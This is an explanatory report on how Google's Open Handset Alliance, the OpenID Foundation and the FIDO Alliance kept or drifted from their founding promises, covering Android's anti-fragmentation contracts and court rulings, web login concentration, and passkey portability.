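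## The Open Handset Alliance and Android

In 2007 Google launched the Open Handset Alliance around Android, its phone operating system, but kept the Android name, the app store and control of the code. When it gave Kubernetes to a foundation in 2015, it handed over the name too.

### The promises of November 2007

On 5 November 2007 Google and 33 other companies announced the Open Handset Alliance. The members included the phone makers HTC, LG, Motorola and Samsung, operators such as China Mobile, T-Mobile and Telefónica, and chip makers such as Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The alliance's *Industry Leaders Announce Open Platform for Mobile Devices* (2007) called Android "the first truly open and comprehensive platform for mobile devices". The members promised to release it under an open-source licence. They said phone makers and operators would be free to customise it, app developers would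 have complete access to a phone's capabilities, and consumers would get cheaper phones.

The Open Handset Alliance was more specific in its *FAQ* (2007), published the same month. It said that companies could offer Hotmail instead of Gmail, and that the public would have access to a code repository managed much like the Linux kernel's.

Neither text mentioned a board, votes or any way for the members to overrule Google. On another page, the Open Handset Alliance said its members shared a commitment to making the first version of Android a commercial success. It had 84 members by then, and companies that wanted to join could send an email.

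Google had bought the start-up behind Android in 2005, and it ran the project. It wrote each new version and then published the source code. It also owned the Android trademark and the app store, which it renamed Google Play in 2012.

Phone makers had good reasons to accept this. Apple had started selling the iPhone in June 2007, and few other phone makers could write a competing system on their own. Android was free, and its open-source licence meant that Google could never take back code it had already released. The licence protected them against that kind of hold-up, but it didn't cover the parts of a phone's software that Google hadn't released.

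### What phone makers signed

Android's chief, Andy Rubin, wrote in *I think I'm having a Gene Amdahl moment* (2011) that all the alliance's founding members had agreed in 2007 not to fragment Android, meaning not to split it into versions that can't run the same apps. The alliance's launch texts did not mention this commitment. Phone makers accepted it in a contract with Google called the Anti-Fragmentation Agreement.

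The contract mattered because the open-source code covered only Android's basic features. The app store, Google Search, Gmail and Maps belonged to Google, and a phone maker that wanted the app store had to sign the contract first. The contract required every device the company sold with Android or a fork of Android, including devices without Google apps, to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass its tests.

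In exchange, the maker could license Google's apps and use Google's proprietary programming interfaces, which let apps use Google's services. The maker could also negotiate a share of Google's advertising revenue.

If a company sold forty Android phone models and released one cheap tablet running a fork without Google software, it would put the app store at risk on all forty phones under the agreement. A start-up with no Android phones could fork the system freely, but it would have no factories or shops. The companies best able to sell a fork in large numbers had therefore promised not to sell one.

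Refusing to sign became a greater disadvantage over time because Google kept adding features to its proprietary interfaces, widening the gap between them and the open code. An app written for those interfaces would not work properly on a fork until its developer adapted it.

### Acer's cancelled phone

Acer, a Taiwanese computer maker, joined the alliance in 2009. On 13 September 2012 it was due to launch a phone called the CloudMobile A800 in Shanghai. The phone ran Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Journalists arrived at the event and learned that it had been cancelled, according to Android Authority's *2012 Acer-Alibaba incident may come back to haunt Google* (2016).

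Accounts of Google's threat differ. Alibaba's cloud unit said that Google had warned Acer it would end their Android agreements, according to Telecompaper's *Acer withdraws from mobile launch after pressure from Google*. 9to5Google reported that Google had called the day before the launch and threatened to expel Acer from the alliance. Either step would have been serious, since about 90% of Acer's phones ran Android, according to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, which also printed Google's reply.

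Google did not deny intervening, and said that every alliance member had committed to "building one Android platform" and to not shipping incompatible versions, such as Aliyun. Members could still take part in "competing ecosystems", so Acer was free to sell Windows phones.

Alibaba answered that Aliyun was a separate system and fundamentally different from Android. Both used Linux, and Aliyun could run some Android apps. Alibaba's spokesman compared Google's claim to saying that anyone who builds in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, is part of Google's campus, and he called for Google to define Android.

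Rubin replied that Aliyun contained Android's runtime, which runs apps, and its framework and tools. According to International Business Times' *Google Continues Its Opposition Against Aliyun OS*, he agreed that Alibaba was under no obligation to be compatible but complained that its app store carried pirated Android apps. Saarinen (2012), in *Google defends Acer threats*, gave the example of a copy of the game Angry Birds Space credited to a developer called "leiguang888".

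Google had the stronger technical argument, because the comparison with Mountain View did not answer the point about shared code. But Android's licence allowed Alibaba to use that code, and Alibaba had never joined the alliance. Google's complaint was really against Acer, and it depended on a term that someone reading the alliance's public promises would not have known about.

The term also meant that Acer could sell a phone that ran no Android apps, but not one that ran only some of them. Google argued that a half-compatible phone does more harm than an unrelated one, because its apps fail in ways that users blame on Android. A half-compatible system is also a more dangerous competitor, because it can attract users with apps that developers have already written. Most phones in China came without Google's app store, so the cancellation did little to protect Google's customers there.

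Alibaba carried on and later sold the system, under the name YunOS, on phones from smaller Chinese makers.

### Whether compatibility needed the ban

The day after the cancelled launch, Rubin explained Google's reasoning on its Android blog (Google, 2012). He imagined a command that puts a phone to sleep for a few milliseconds to save power. If one manufacturer misread the number as seconds, the phone would sleep a thousand times too long, and Google Maps would barely work on it. Users would leave Android, developers would follow them, and everyone who had invested in the platform would lose. Google gave away the software that tests for such mistakes.

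This is a real problem, and developers benefit when one version of an app runs on every phone. But Rubin's example justifies requiring the tests only for phones that carry the Android name or Google's apps. It doesn't explain why a company that sells compatible phones may not also sell an incompatible one under another name. Google could have reserved the Android trademark for phones that passed. It later told the European courts that this would not have prevented confusion, but it gave no detailed evidence for this.

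Google had a stronger argument about cause and effect. Its critics cited Android's enormous growth as proof that fragmentation had never threatened it. Google replied that Android might have grown so fast because of the ban, and that open-source systems with looser rules had done worse. The reply is logically sound, but the courts never settled whether it was factually correct.

Some evidence suggests that allowing forks does not fragment Android. Amazon has sold tablets running its own Android fork since 2011, and developers did not abandon Android because of them. This is a weak test, because there were only a few forks while Google generally banned them. In October 2018 Google announced that companies distributing its apps could also build incompatible phones and tablets for Europe, and Android there has not broken up into rival versions.

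Companies may avoid forking Android only because a fork without Google's app store is too hard to sell. In 2019, American sanctions cut off Huawei's access to Google's apps on new phones, and it kept selling Android-based phones without them. Its European sales collapsed, although the sanctions soon cut off its supply of advanced chips too. If the lack of Google's app store is enough to keep most companies from forking Android, Google needed its ban on forks much less than it claimed.

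### The European case

The European Commission opened its case in April 2015, two years after a complaint from FairSearch, an association of technology companies. In July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion, then its largest fine on a single company. It objected to several kinds of contract, and only one of its findings concerned fragmentation.

| What Google required | Commission, 2018 | General Court, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2026 |
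|---|---|---|---|
| Phone makers had to install Google Search and Chrome to get the app store | Illegal | Upheld | Upheld |
| Phone makers that wanted Google's apps could not sell incompatible forks | Illegal | Upheld | Upheld |
| Some companies got a share of advertising revenue only if they installed no rival search service across an agreed range of devices | Illegal | Annulled | Not restored |
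| Fine | €4.343 billion | €4.125 billion | €4.125 billion |

The General Court, the first court to hear challenges to Commission decisions, threw out the finding on revenue sharing because the Commission had made errors in its analysis and had not given Google a proper hearing on the issue. The court cut the fine by only about 5%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) explains that, in its finding on forks, the Commission accepted that Google could demand compatibility on devices that carried its apps, but found it illegal to extend that demand to devices that didn't. The General Court treated much of Google's defence as irrelevant because it was about protecting users of those apps.

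The most damaging evidence came from Google's internal documents and Amazon's search for manufacturers. The General Court concluded from the documents that Google had designed the agreements partly to deprive unapproved forks of a market. When Amazon sought manufacturers for devices running its fork, Fire OS, six of the largest refused, saying that accepting would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The judges accepted that Fire OS might have failed for other reasons too, such as its lack of Google's app store, but noted that some of those reasons resulted from Google's own policy.

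On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal. The court's summary, *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), states that the General Court was entitled to reject Google's justifications for the agreements. But in the judgment itself, the court did not examine whether the agreements had been necessary, because it held that Google was disputing the facts, which an appeal can't reopen.

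### The Korean case

South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, examined the anti-fragmentation agreements on their own. In September 2021 it announced a fine of 207 billion won, then about $177 million, and told Google to stop making access to its app store depend on them. It found that Google had also enforced the agreements on products other than phones, such as watches and smart speakers. Samsung, for example, had put a modified version of Android on its first Galaxy Gear watch in 2013 and dropped that version after Google objected. Its next watches ran Tizen, an operating system it had helped develop.

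This is harder to defend than the Acer case. A rule that makes the same app work on every phone has an obvious benefit, but in 2013 Google had no Android system for watches that Samsung's could have been compatible with. The Seoul High Court upheld the authority's decision in January 2024.

### What phone makers sign now

The agreement survives as the Android Compatibility Commitment. In the UK, a phone maker must sign it to use the Android name and logo or to license Google's apps, according to *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs*, an appendix to a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority. A maker that licenses the apps pays Google a fee for each device and must put the app store's icon on the home screen, with a folder that holds Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Search and Chrome have separate, free licences with no conditions on where they appear.

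Google also pays manufacturers that display Search and Chrome prominently. The regulator examined five manufacturers that accounted for about three-quarters of the UK's Android smartphones in 2024. The payments covered the fees of all five, which also received a share of Google's revenue. The regulator concluded that these payments gave manufacturers a strong reason to stay with Android and made it harder for a rival system to enter the market.

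Under these terms, the alliance's 2007 answer about Hotmail and Gmail is still true of the open-source code, because manufacturers can remove anything they like from it. But a manufacturer that wants the app store in Britain must now install Gmail, though it can also install a competing email app.

The alliance now seems inactive. In 2026 its *Members* page still listed Sprint Nextel, Sony Ericsson and ST-Ericsson, none of which has existed under that name for more than a decade. Google last cited the alliance's rules prominently in the Acer dispute. The competition authorities based their cases on the contracts each manufacturer signed with Google, because those contracts were what bound the manufacturers.

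### Development behind closed doors

Android's code has never been as public as the Linux kernel's, whose developers argue over changes on open mailing lists. In 2011 Google withheld the source code for Honeycomb, a version for tablets, and Rubin called this a temporary delay. Google published it that November, along with the code for the next version.

For years afterwards Google developed some parts of Android in public, including its Bluetooth software, and the rest in private. At the end of March 2025 it moved all of the work to internal branches, which only its own staff and licensed partners can see. Google said that keeping the public and private copies in step had wasted its engineers' time. It still publishes the source code when it releases a version, and the licence has not changed.

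Manufacturers with a Google licence lost little, but outsiders can no longer follow the work as it happens, and anyone who offers a fix may be correcting code that Google has already rewritten. In June 2025 Google also stopped publishing files that volunteers had used to adapt Android to its Pixel phones, and in January 2026 it said it would publish source code twice a year instead of every quarter. Each change was small and had a plausible engineering reason, but together they have made the repository quite different from the one the alliance described in 2007.

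### Identity checks for app developers

Google's control over apps from outside its store drew more protest. Android users have always been able to install an app from a website or another store. In August 2025 Google announced that phones it certified would install only apps whose developers had registered with the company. Developers would have to give a legal name, address and phone number, and some would have to show an official identity document. The rule was due to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to reach other countries from 2027.

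Google justified the identity requirement as a way to reduce fraud. It said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in apps from its own store, and that criminals it blocked returned under new names. Having to register under a real identity makes that harder. Google has an interest in the outcome of its comparison, but phone scams that trick people into installing fake banking apps are a serious problem in several of the countries it chose.

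F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, said Google's registration rule would end the project in its current form. It can't force the hundreds of programmers whose apps it carries to register with Google, and if it registered the apps itself, it would in effect take them over from their authors. Other critics worried about developers who need anonymity, such as those who write tools for dissidents. They also objected that developers who had no dealings with Google's store would need Google's permission to reach users.

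In November 2025 Google said it would let experienced users install unregistered apps after warnings, and it later added a one-day wait so that a scammer on the phone couldn't rush a victim through the steps. It also planned free accounts for students and hobbyists who share an app with a few people. These changes address much of the practical objection, but F-Droid's ordinary users would still face a deliberately slow procedure. The rule doesn't cover phones that run Android forks without Google's certification, but that doesn't help people who can't find one in a shop.

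Meanwhile, on 16 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) adopted a decision setting out how Google must give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features as its own services. The alliance had promised developers complete access to a phone's capabilities in 2007, but in Europe it took a law to require equal access to these features for competing AI services.

### A company's project from the start

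This was not capture, because the Open Handset Alliance never showed any sign of having decisions that members could control. Google led Android before the alliance existed and has led it ever since. The other founders contributed their names, chips and phones, but did not share ownership of the trademark or the app store. Many of them benefited from the arrangement, which gave them a free operating system and, later, regular payments. The makers of forks and their potential customers lost the most, and they had never been members.

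The alliance's record on its commitments is mixed. Google has kept the clearest one, the open-source licence, for nineteen years, and Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei have all used it. The promise that manufacturers would be free to customise Android was misleading from the start, because Google attached a limit that the public texts left out. The public repository moved away from the original commitment, slowly at first and then quickly.

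Google's decision to make Kubernetes independent suggests why it never did the same with Android. When it made Kubernetes independent in 2015, Google was behind Amazon in cloud computing, and a neutral Kubernetes could weaken Amazon's hold on customers. Android protected Google's large lead in search as people began searching on their phones. Most of Google's revenue came from advertising, mainly on its search engine. A neutral owner of Android could have let manufacturers choose other search engines and still given them the app store.

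## The OpenID Foundation and web login

Google kept Android's name and app store, so the members of the Open Handset Alliance never had much to govern. OpenID, a system for logging in to websites, was instead meant to have no owner. Brad Fitzpatrick, creator of the blogging site LiveJournal, designed it in 2005. In 2007 a group of developers, mostly from small identity companies, set up the OpenID Foundation to look after it.

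### An address as an identity

Fitzpatrick wanted people to be able to comment on one another's blogs without opening an account on each. In OpenID, a person's identity was a web address. Suppose Ana has a blog at ana.example and wants to comment on Ben's. She types her address into Ben's site, which fetches her page and finds a hidden line of code naming a login server. Ben's site sends her browser to that server, where she logs in without Ben's site seeing her password. The server then sends her back with a signed statement that she controls ana.example.

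Ana could run the login server herself or use someone else's, and Ben needed no prior agreement with whoever ran it. The blog post *OpenID* (intertwingly, 2005) identified this lack of central registration as the key point of the design. If Ana fell out with her login provider, she could edit the hidden line to name another one, and every site would still identify her by the same address. In slides for a talk that August, Fitzpatrick (2005) listed as one of OpenID's virtues that it "survives if companies turn evil or go out of business".

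Few people had a web address of their own, though. Fitzpatrick counted more than 10 million OpenID users "who don't know it", because blog hosts such as LiveJournal had turned their customers' blog addresses into OpenIDs. Those customers could log in to other sites, but they couldn't take the address with them if they left, because the host owned it. From the start, only people with their own domain had the full independence the design offered.

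### What the foundation promised

In February 2007, David Recordon of the internet security company VeriSign proposed the foundation to OpenID's mailing list in *Update on recent discussions, thinking, preliminary activities* (Recordon, 2007). He and his co-signers gave practical reasons, saying that OpenID needed stable hosting, joint marketing, someone to hire lawyers, and an owner for its trademark and other intellectual property. Six of the seven proposed directors worked for companies with an interest in online identity, and the seventh was independent.

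The foundation's best-known phrase came from David Connell, the lawyer drafting its legal papers. In May 2007 the founders sent him a list of purposes: helping the community write specifications, managing intellectual property, and promoting OpenID to individuals, login providers and websites. Connell wanted the wording to refer to a public benefit. In emails reproduced in *OpenID Foundation* (Reed, 2007), he pointed to the charters of Mozilla and Apache and offered two sentences of his own, which went into the bylaws almost unchanged.

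The first purpose listed in the OpenID Foundation (2007) bylaws was to promote OpenID "as a framework for user-centric identity on the Internet". The second was to hold OpenID's intellectual property and give the public equal access to it "at no charge". Anyone can check whether the foundation has kept the second commitment, but the first is harder to check because the bylaws didn't define user-centric identity.

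The OpenID Foundation's board approved a patent policy in December 2007 (*OpenID Intellectual Property Policy Approved*, 2007). Contributors sign an agreement not to sue anyone for implementing the specifications. NetMesh, one of the companies behind the foundation, had registered OpenID as a US trademark, which it handed over in March 2008. By comparison, Synadia took seven years to hand over the NATS trademark.

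### Large companies join the board

On 7 February 2008 Google, IBM, Microsoft, VeriSign and Yahoo became the foundation's first corporate board members. In its announcement, the OpenID Foundation (2008) went further than its bylaws, describing OpenIDs as "portable Web identities" and promising an internet that "helps people take control of how their personal information is used online". In a separate post the same day, the OpenID Foundation (2008) stressed that its board made no decisions about the specifications, which members vote on.

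The foundation at first deliberately kept company directors in a minority on its board. When PayPal joined, the board had seven directors elected by the community and five from companies (OpenID Foundation, 2009). Facebook joined within weeks, and the foundation added an eighth community director to preserve the balance, which left eight community directors and seven from companies (OpenID Foundation, 2009).

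Community directors later lost that majority, falling from just over half the board to less than a third. The OpenID Foundation (2023) acknowledged that "for many years" the board had six or seven directors from its highest-paying members, three from the community and one from the ordinary corporate members. In November 2023 the directors voted unanimously to add community and corporate seats as the number of highest-paying members grew. The foundation had 12 such members by then, so the change slowed the community's decline more than it reversed it.

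Companies were also more willing to issue OpenIDs than to accept them. By January 2009 well over half a billion accounts could serve as OpenIDs, but only about 30,000 sites accepted them. Issuing logins lets a company keep its customers and learn which sites they visit, while accepting them means relying on a rival to vouch for its users. Yahoo had become the largest issuer a year earlier, according to InternetNews' *OpenID Gets Star Power*, which also reported doubts that enough sites would ever accept OpenID.

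Facebook ran its own login system, Facebook Connect, while sitting on the foundation's board. In *Responding to criticisms about OpenID*, a post on his blog Factory Joe, the developer Chris Messina predicted that a login network run by a single company "will always fail on the internet". He thought people would want to choose their login provider as they choose a bank, but most turned out to prefer just clicking a button.

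### From OpenID to OpenID Connect

The original OpenID was awkward to use. It identified people by web addresses, which wasn't how they thought of themselves, and many had an OpenID without knowing what to type. It was also open to phishing, since a malicious site could send users to a convincing copy of their provider's login page. Websites also wanted users' names and email addresses, which the basic protocol left to extensions.

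Meanwhile, developers were adopting OAuth, a protocol that lets one application use a person's data in another without receiving their password. In February 2014 the foundation published OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth 2.0. OpenID Connect keeps the name of the original 2005 OpenID and the idea of logging in through a third party, but little else.

Before a site can offer this kind of login, its developer normally has to register it with each provider. For Google, the developer enters the address to which Google should return users, and Google issues the site an identifier and a secret. When a user clicks "Sign in with Google", the site sends the user's browser to Google with that identifier. Google checks the user's password or passkey and sends the browser back to the site with a short-lived code. The site's server sends the code and the secret to Google and receives an ID token,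 a message that Google has signed. The server checks the signature, confirms that Google issued the token for this site, and looks up the user's account.

The main difference from the old design is that the token identifies Ana by a code Google assigned to her. She can't point that code at a different provider the way she could with ana.example. She also can't use her own login server unless the site's developer has registered with it.

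Registration favours large providers, though no rule requires it. If Ben turns his blog into a shop, he can add Google in perhaps an afternoon and serve most of his customers, while adding Ana's own server would take about as long and serve only her. He will add one or two more large providers and stop. Optional parts of the specification would let a site discover an unfamiliar provider and register with it automatically, or accept one running on the user's own phone. Large providers have had little reason to support these options, and few shops would notice if they did.

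Developers preferred OpenID Connect because many already used OAuth, the messages were in a format that web programmers handled every day, and it worked well in phone apps. Customers clicked once, and the site received an email address that the provider had usually verified. Sites could also stop storing passwords. Orbital Flower's *Whatever happened to OpenID* gives the example of Gawker Media, whose 2010 breach exposed passwords for 1.4 million accounts. Readers who had logged in through Facebook or Twitter had no Gawker password to lose. Google switched off the old protocol in April 2015, which left many sites with no choice.

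The five editors of the new standard worked for Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Ping Identity and the Nomura Research Institute. Their jobs are weak evidence that companies captured the standard, because the popularity of Facebook's login shows that sites would have chosen large providers anyway. The standard has also helped those providers' competitors. Many universities, employers and small software companies run their own OpenID Connect servers, because they control both the servers and the sites that accept logins from them.

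### How concentrated web login is

*The Prevalence of Single Sign-On on the Web* (Ardi and Calder, 2023) found that, among the 10,000 most popular websites, 58% of those with a login accept a well-known provider such as Google, Facebook or Apple. The figure does not show how those providers compare with one another.

Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) come closer to a ranking in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*. They scanned the 100,000 most popular sites for passkey support, including support through an outside login provider. Among the supporting sites that used such a provider, about 70% to 75% offered Google, 15% to 18% Microsoft, 8% to 12% Apple, and 5% to 8% GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The sample leaves out Facebook and includes many sites only because they offer one of these four providers, so it can't show what share of the whole web offers Google. But Google's lead over the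 other three is too wide to be an accident of sampling.

People's own choices are even more lopsided. *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023) describes an experiment with 200 people, of whom 110 preferred to log in through another company. Of those 110, 89 picked Google, 11 Facebook and 10 Apple. Many gave convenience as the reason, since they were already logged in to Gmail. Some changed their minds after seeing which personal data each provider would release to the site, usually moving to more private options. So part of Google's lead comes from people not knowing what data they are agreeing to share.

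A person who uses one provider everywhere lets that company see which sites they log in to and when. If the company closes their account, they may lose access to all those sites. In return, a large security team protects their login. Bhardwaj and Sastry point out that anyone with a passkey on their Google account can in effect use it on thousands of sites that never added passkeys.

### The letter to Apple

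In June 2019 Apple, which was not a member of the foundation, announced Sign in with Apple. The product was largely based on OpenID Connect but departed from it in several places. On 27 June the foundation's chairman, Sakimura, wrote to Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi. In *Open Letter from the OpenID Foundation to Apple* (2019), he welcomed the product but warned that the differences exposed users to greater security and privacy risks and made extra work for developers. The foundation's certification team had published a list of the differences.

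He asked Apple to close the gaps, run the foundation's tests, state publicly that its system worked with standard software, and join the foundation.

Apple had fixed the critical problems by 30 September, while the product was still in testing, according to Sakimura's *Apple Successfully Implements OpenID Connect with Sign In with Apple* (2019). Some oddities remained. For example, Apple did not yet publish a file that lets existing software configure itself. The second letter again suggested the tests but did not repeat the invitation to join.

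In three months, the foundation thus got most of what mattered to users in its request, although it had no authority over Apple. Apple had its own reasons to agree, since developers were complaining too and a login that works with existing software spreads faster. The letter also asked for nothing that would have reduced Apple's control. The foundation did not ask Apple to let people move their Apple login to another provider, a request that would have been a much harder test.

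### Open banking

The foundation served a public programme most clearly in banking. In 2017 Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. Ordinary OAuth gives developers many options, some too weak for bank accounts. The foundation had begun writing a stricter profile of OAuth, the Financial-grade API, or FAPI. It can tie an app's access token to the app's cryptographic certificate, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.

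Britain's scheme adopted FAPI, and Australia and Brazil built it into their national rules. Brazil also requires banks to pass the foundation's conformance tests. The foundation later looked at whether the same standards could speed up health record sharing, according to a list of its papers kept by Hack Liberty (2023).

Open banking also shows that the protocol doesn't have to concentrate logins among a few providers. In Britain and Brazil, an authorised app can register automatically with participating banks, so adding the twentieth bank takes far less work than adding the first. A bank can't refuse an app merely because it competes with the bank's own. The same family of specifications produced a different market because regulators had decided which apps banks must accept, much as state laws gave Global Privacy Control a legal force that Do Not Track lacked.

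### What the foundation owed to users

The foundation has kept its promise of free access. Nearly two decades later, anyone can download and implement the specifications without paying for a licence. It also added a certification programme that the 2007 bylaws didn't mention, in which companies run the foundation's tests on their own software and publish the results. By October 2015 it had issued 48 certifications covering 16 implementations, according to the OpenID Foundation's *October 29, 2015 OpenID Board Meeting Minutes* (2015). Both commitments required little sacrifice from the large members, since a free and reliable login protocol leads more sites to use their login buttons.

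User-controlled identity is harder to judge because the foundation came close to promising it but never did. The bylaws bound it to promote a "framework for user-centric identity", which is an aim rather than a promise. The 2008 announcement called OpenIDs portable, which was true for Ana but false for nearly everyone with a Yahoo account. Fitzpatrick's stronger idea, an identity that would outlast any company, appeared in his slides but never in the foundation's purposes.

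The foundation's aim also became looser. In October 2012, Sakimura (2012) proposed in *Expanded version* that the board define "user-centric" as "user having direct or indirect control". Almost any login meets that definition, even one where a person only decides whether to press Google's consent button. The foundation broke no promise that a user could have enforced, but it moved far from what people reading its purposes in 2007 would have expected.

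The foundation has since returned to the older idea. Under a newer set of specifications, a government or university can issue a signed credential to an app on someone's phone, and the person can show it directly to a website. The issuer does not need to learn where they used it. By the end of 2026, EU countries must offer residents digital wallets built partly on these specifications. Wallet holders will still need an issuer and an approved app, whereas in 2005 Ana needed only a web page and a server.

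## The FIDO Alliance and passkeys

When someone signs in to a shop with Google, Google still has to verify their identity, and for years it relied mostly on a password. The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance formed in July 2012 to replace passwords. PayPal, one of its six founders, wanted to reduce fraud on its customers' accounts. The other five sold parts of the solution. Lenovo made laptops with fingerprint readers, Validity made the sensors, Infineon made security chips, Agnitio worked on voice recognition, and Nok Nok Labs worked on login software.

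### The promises of February 2013

*Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance* (2013), the FIDO Alliance's launch announcement of 12 February, contains its founding commitment. The founders promised an open protocol that would give people "the option to replace passwords". They also said that new manufacturers could easily enter the market and that users would be "free to select any FIDO-compliant token type", where a token is the device or sensor that proves who they are.

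The founders also told online services that FIDO "shifts control to providers", so that sites could strengthen their own logins. This can conflict with the promise that people may use any compliant device, because a site that decides which devices it trusts may reject the one a person has chosen.

The week the alliance launched, The Register doubted that enough companies would implement the standard and said the plan also left unclear what would happen to tokens when someone replaced or wiped a device. Companies joined quickly, and by October the FIDO Alliance (2013) had 53 members, with Google, BlackBerry and MasterCard among the 11 on its board. The question about replaced devices remained unresolved for much longer.

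The FIDO Alliance's *Membership Agreement* (2015), a contract that members sign, made the mission a "shared material obligation". Members were to write open specifications, free of patent claims, and submit mature ones to recognised standards bodies. The alliance did this with its web login interface, announcing in *FIDO Authentication Poised for Continued Growth* that it was giving the interface to W3C. W3C approved the result, WebAuthn, in March 2019, so W3C's royalty-free patent policy now covers it. But the contract did not require members to use any specification the alliance approved.

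### A login with no shared secret

Suppose Ana opens an account with a bank at bank.example. Her phone creates a pair of linked keys. It sends the public key to the bank and keeps the private key, as ID Tech explains. The bank can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

When Ana logs in, the bank sends a long random number called a challenge. Her browser passes it to the phone along with the address of the site she is visiting. The phone asks for her fingerprint or PIN, which it never sends to the bank. It then uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together, and the bank checks the signature. A thief who copies the bank's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

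Passkeys stop phishing by tying each key to a web address. If a criminal lures Ana to a copy of the bank's page at another address, her browser finds no key for that address. Even if the criminal relays a genuine challenge from the bank, any signature would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. A code sent by text message lacks this protection because Ana can read it and type it into the wrong page.

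### From hardware keys to passkeys

Shic writes in *Security vendors join forces to make passkeys more portable for everyone*, a post for the password manager Bitwarden, that the designers of WebAuthn assumed a private key would always stay in hardware. That was very secure, but a person who lost the device lost the key to every site.

In spring 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft said they would expand their support for passwordless login, as Biometric Update noted. That autumn Apple introduced passkeys with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. A passkey uses the same kind of key pair, but a password manager copies the private key, in encrypted form, to the owner's other devices. The manager may come from Apple, Google or a smaller company such as 1Password. Someone who loses a phone can sign in to the manager on a new one and recover the keys.

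Syncing passkeys through password managers made them practical for ordinary people, but it also gave attackers a new target, because anyone who gets into the manager may get every key in it. *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, published in July 2026 by the security company SpecterOps, covers Microsoft's syncing system and the export features of two other managers, Bitwarden and KeePassXC.

### How many people use them

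In October 2024 the FIDO Alliance reported that people could use passkeys with more than 12 billion online accounts. That total includes accounts whose owners have never created a passkey. The Alliance also said passkey logins were up to 75% faster and 20% more successful than password logins, with or without a second step such as a text message.

Amazon's figures are more useful because they count customers who use passkeys. SecurityWeek reported 175 million in October 2024, and Amazon reported more than 500 million by early 2026 in an announcement that the FIDO Alliance reposted. Amazon has a seat on the alliance's board and an interest in reporting growth, but generous counting alone is unlikely to explain a near tripling in about a year and a half.

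Regulators account for some of the growth. The Philippines told banks to phase out one-time codes sent by text and email by 2026, and Japan's financial regulator was moving to require passkeys, Biometric Update reported.

None of these figures measures how much fraud passkeys have prevented. Many sites that offer passkeys also keep the password as a fallback, and criminals can still phish for it. The protection is therefore strongest at companies that have removed passwords.

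### The lock-in complaint

At first an iPhone could store passkeys only in Apple's manager. Apple opened its phones to rival managers in September 2023, and Google did the same on Android a month later. But people still couldn't move their existing passkeys between managers. Someone with passkeys at eighty sites who wanted to switch from Apple's manager to 1Password had to log in to each site and create a new one. Google product managers later acknowledged that passkeys "couldn't be transferred at all" (Pralle and Desai, *Switching password managers is easy and safe on Android*, 2026).

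This lock-in was milder than that of "Sign in with Google", because passkey users could always switch managers by setting up their passkeys again. But each new passkey made switching more work, which benefited Apple and Google, whose passkey managers came with the phone.

Armin Ronacher, a programmer known for his open-source web tools, complained in September 2025 that taking this control away from users "is not an accident". He pointed to the treatment of KeePassXC, a free, open-source password manager that stores passwords in an encrypted file on the user's own computer. KeePassXC added support for passkeys in March 2024 and let users export them to an unencrypted file.

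Tim Cappalli, an editor of the WebAuthn specification who now represents Okta on the FIDO board, objected on the project's public issue tracker. He warned that speakers at industry events were likely to cite KeePassXC as a reason for certifying passkey managers and making them identify themselves, which would allow sites to block it. He wrote that he had previously opposed such identification but was reconsidering.

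His concern about the file was reasonable. Passkeys resist phishing partly because people can't hand them over, and a person who can export a key can be talked into exporting it. But one of the main reasons people choose KeePassXC is to have a backup that doesn't depend on any company, and password managers have always let customers export passwords. KeePassXC kept the feature and added a warning that the file would be "vulnerable to theft and unauthorized use" if left unsecured, which seems proportionate. Letting sites refuse a whole program because of one export button would be a much larger step.

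### Device checks

Sites can already refuse devices by model. When a security key creates a key pair, it can add an attestation, a statement signed by the manufacturer that proves which model it is. The site can then choose to accept only models on its list. Corbado, which sells passkey software, found that KeePassXC supplied a placeholder instead of a model number and included no attestation, so a site couldn't confirm what had made the passkey.

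Attestation has good uses, such as letting a bank that gives its staff one model of security key reject all others. Shops would find it hard to abuse, because the passkeys that Apple and Google sync for ordinary customers normally carry no attestation, and a shop that required it would turn most of those customers away. The risk is greater where people can't switch to another provider. Ronacher noted that government login systems had already used attestation to restrict which keys people may use.

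### Credential exchange

Smaller companies began the work on moving passkeys between password managers. According to Shic, developers from 1Password, Dashlane, Bitwarden and NordPass built a limited prototype in early 2023. All four companies stood to gain if customers could leave Apple's and Google's managers. In October 2024 the FIDO Alliance published two drafts. One was the *Credential Exchange Protocol* (2024), whose editors included staff from those four companies and Google.

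The other draft, the Credential Exchange Format, defines how to store a passkey so that another password manager can read it. The protocol covers sending it: the new manager supplies a public key, and the old one encrypts the passkeys with it so that only the new one can open them.

According to 1Password, the format became a Proposed Standard, the alliance's highest grade, in August 2025. Delitz (2025) reported in *WebAuthn Credential Exchange Protocol (CXP) & Format (CXF)* that the target for the protocol was early 2026, but the FIDO Alliance's *Download Credential Exchange Specifications* still listed it as a working draft in June 2026.

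Apple shipped transfers in iOS 26 and macOS 26 in September 2025 without waiting for the protocol, letting people move passkeys into and out of its manager, as 9to5Mac described. Google followed in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google's June update finally fixes Android's biggest password headache* (2026). By September, Android users could move passkeys between Google's manager, 1Password, Bitwarden and Dashlane.

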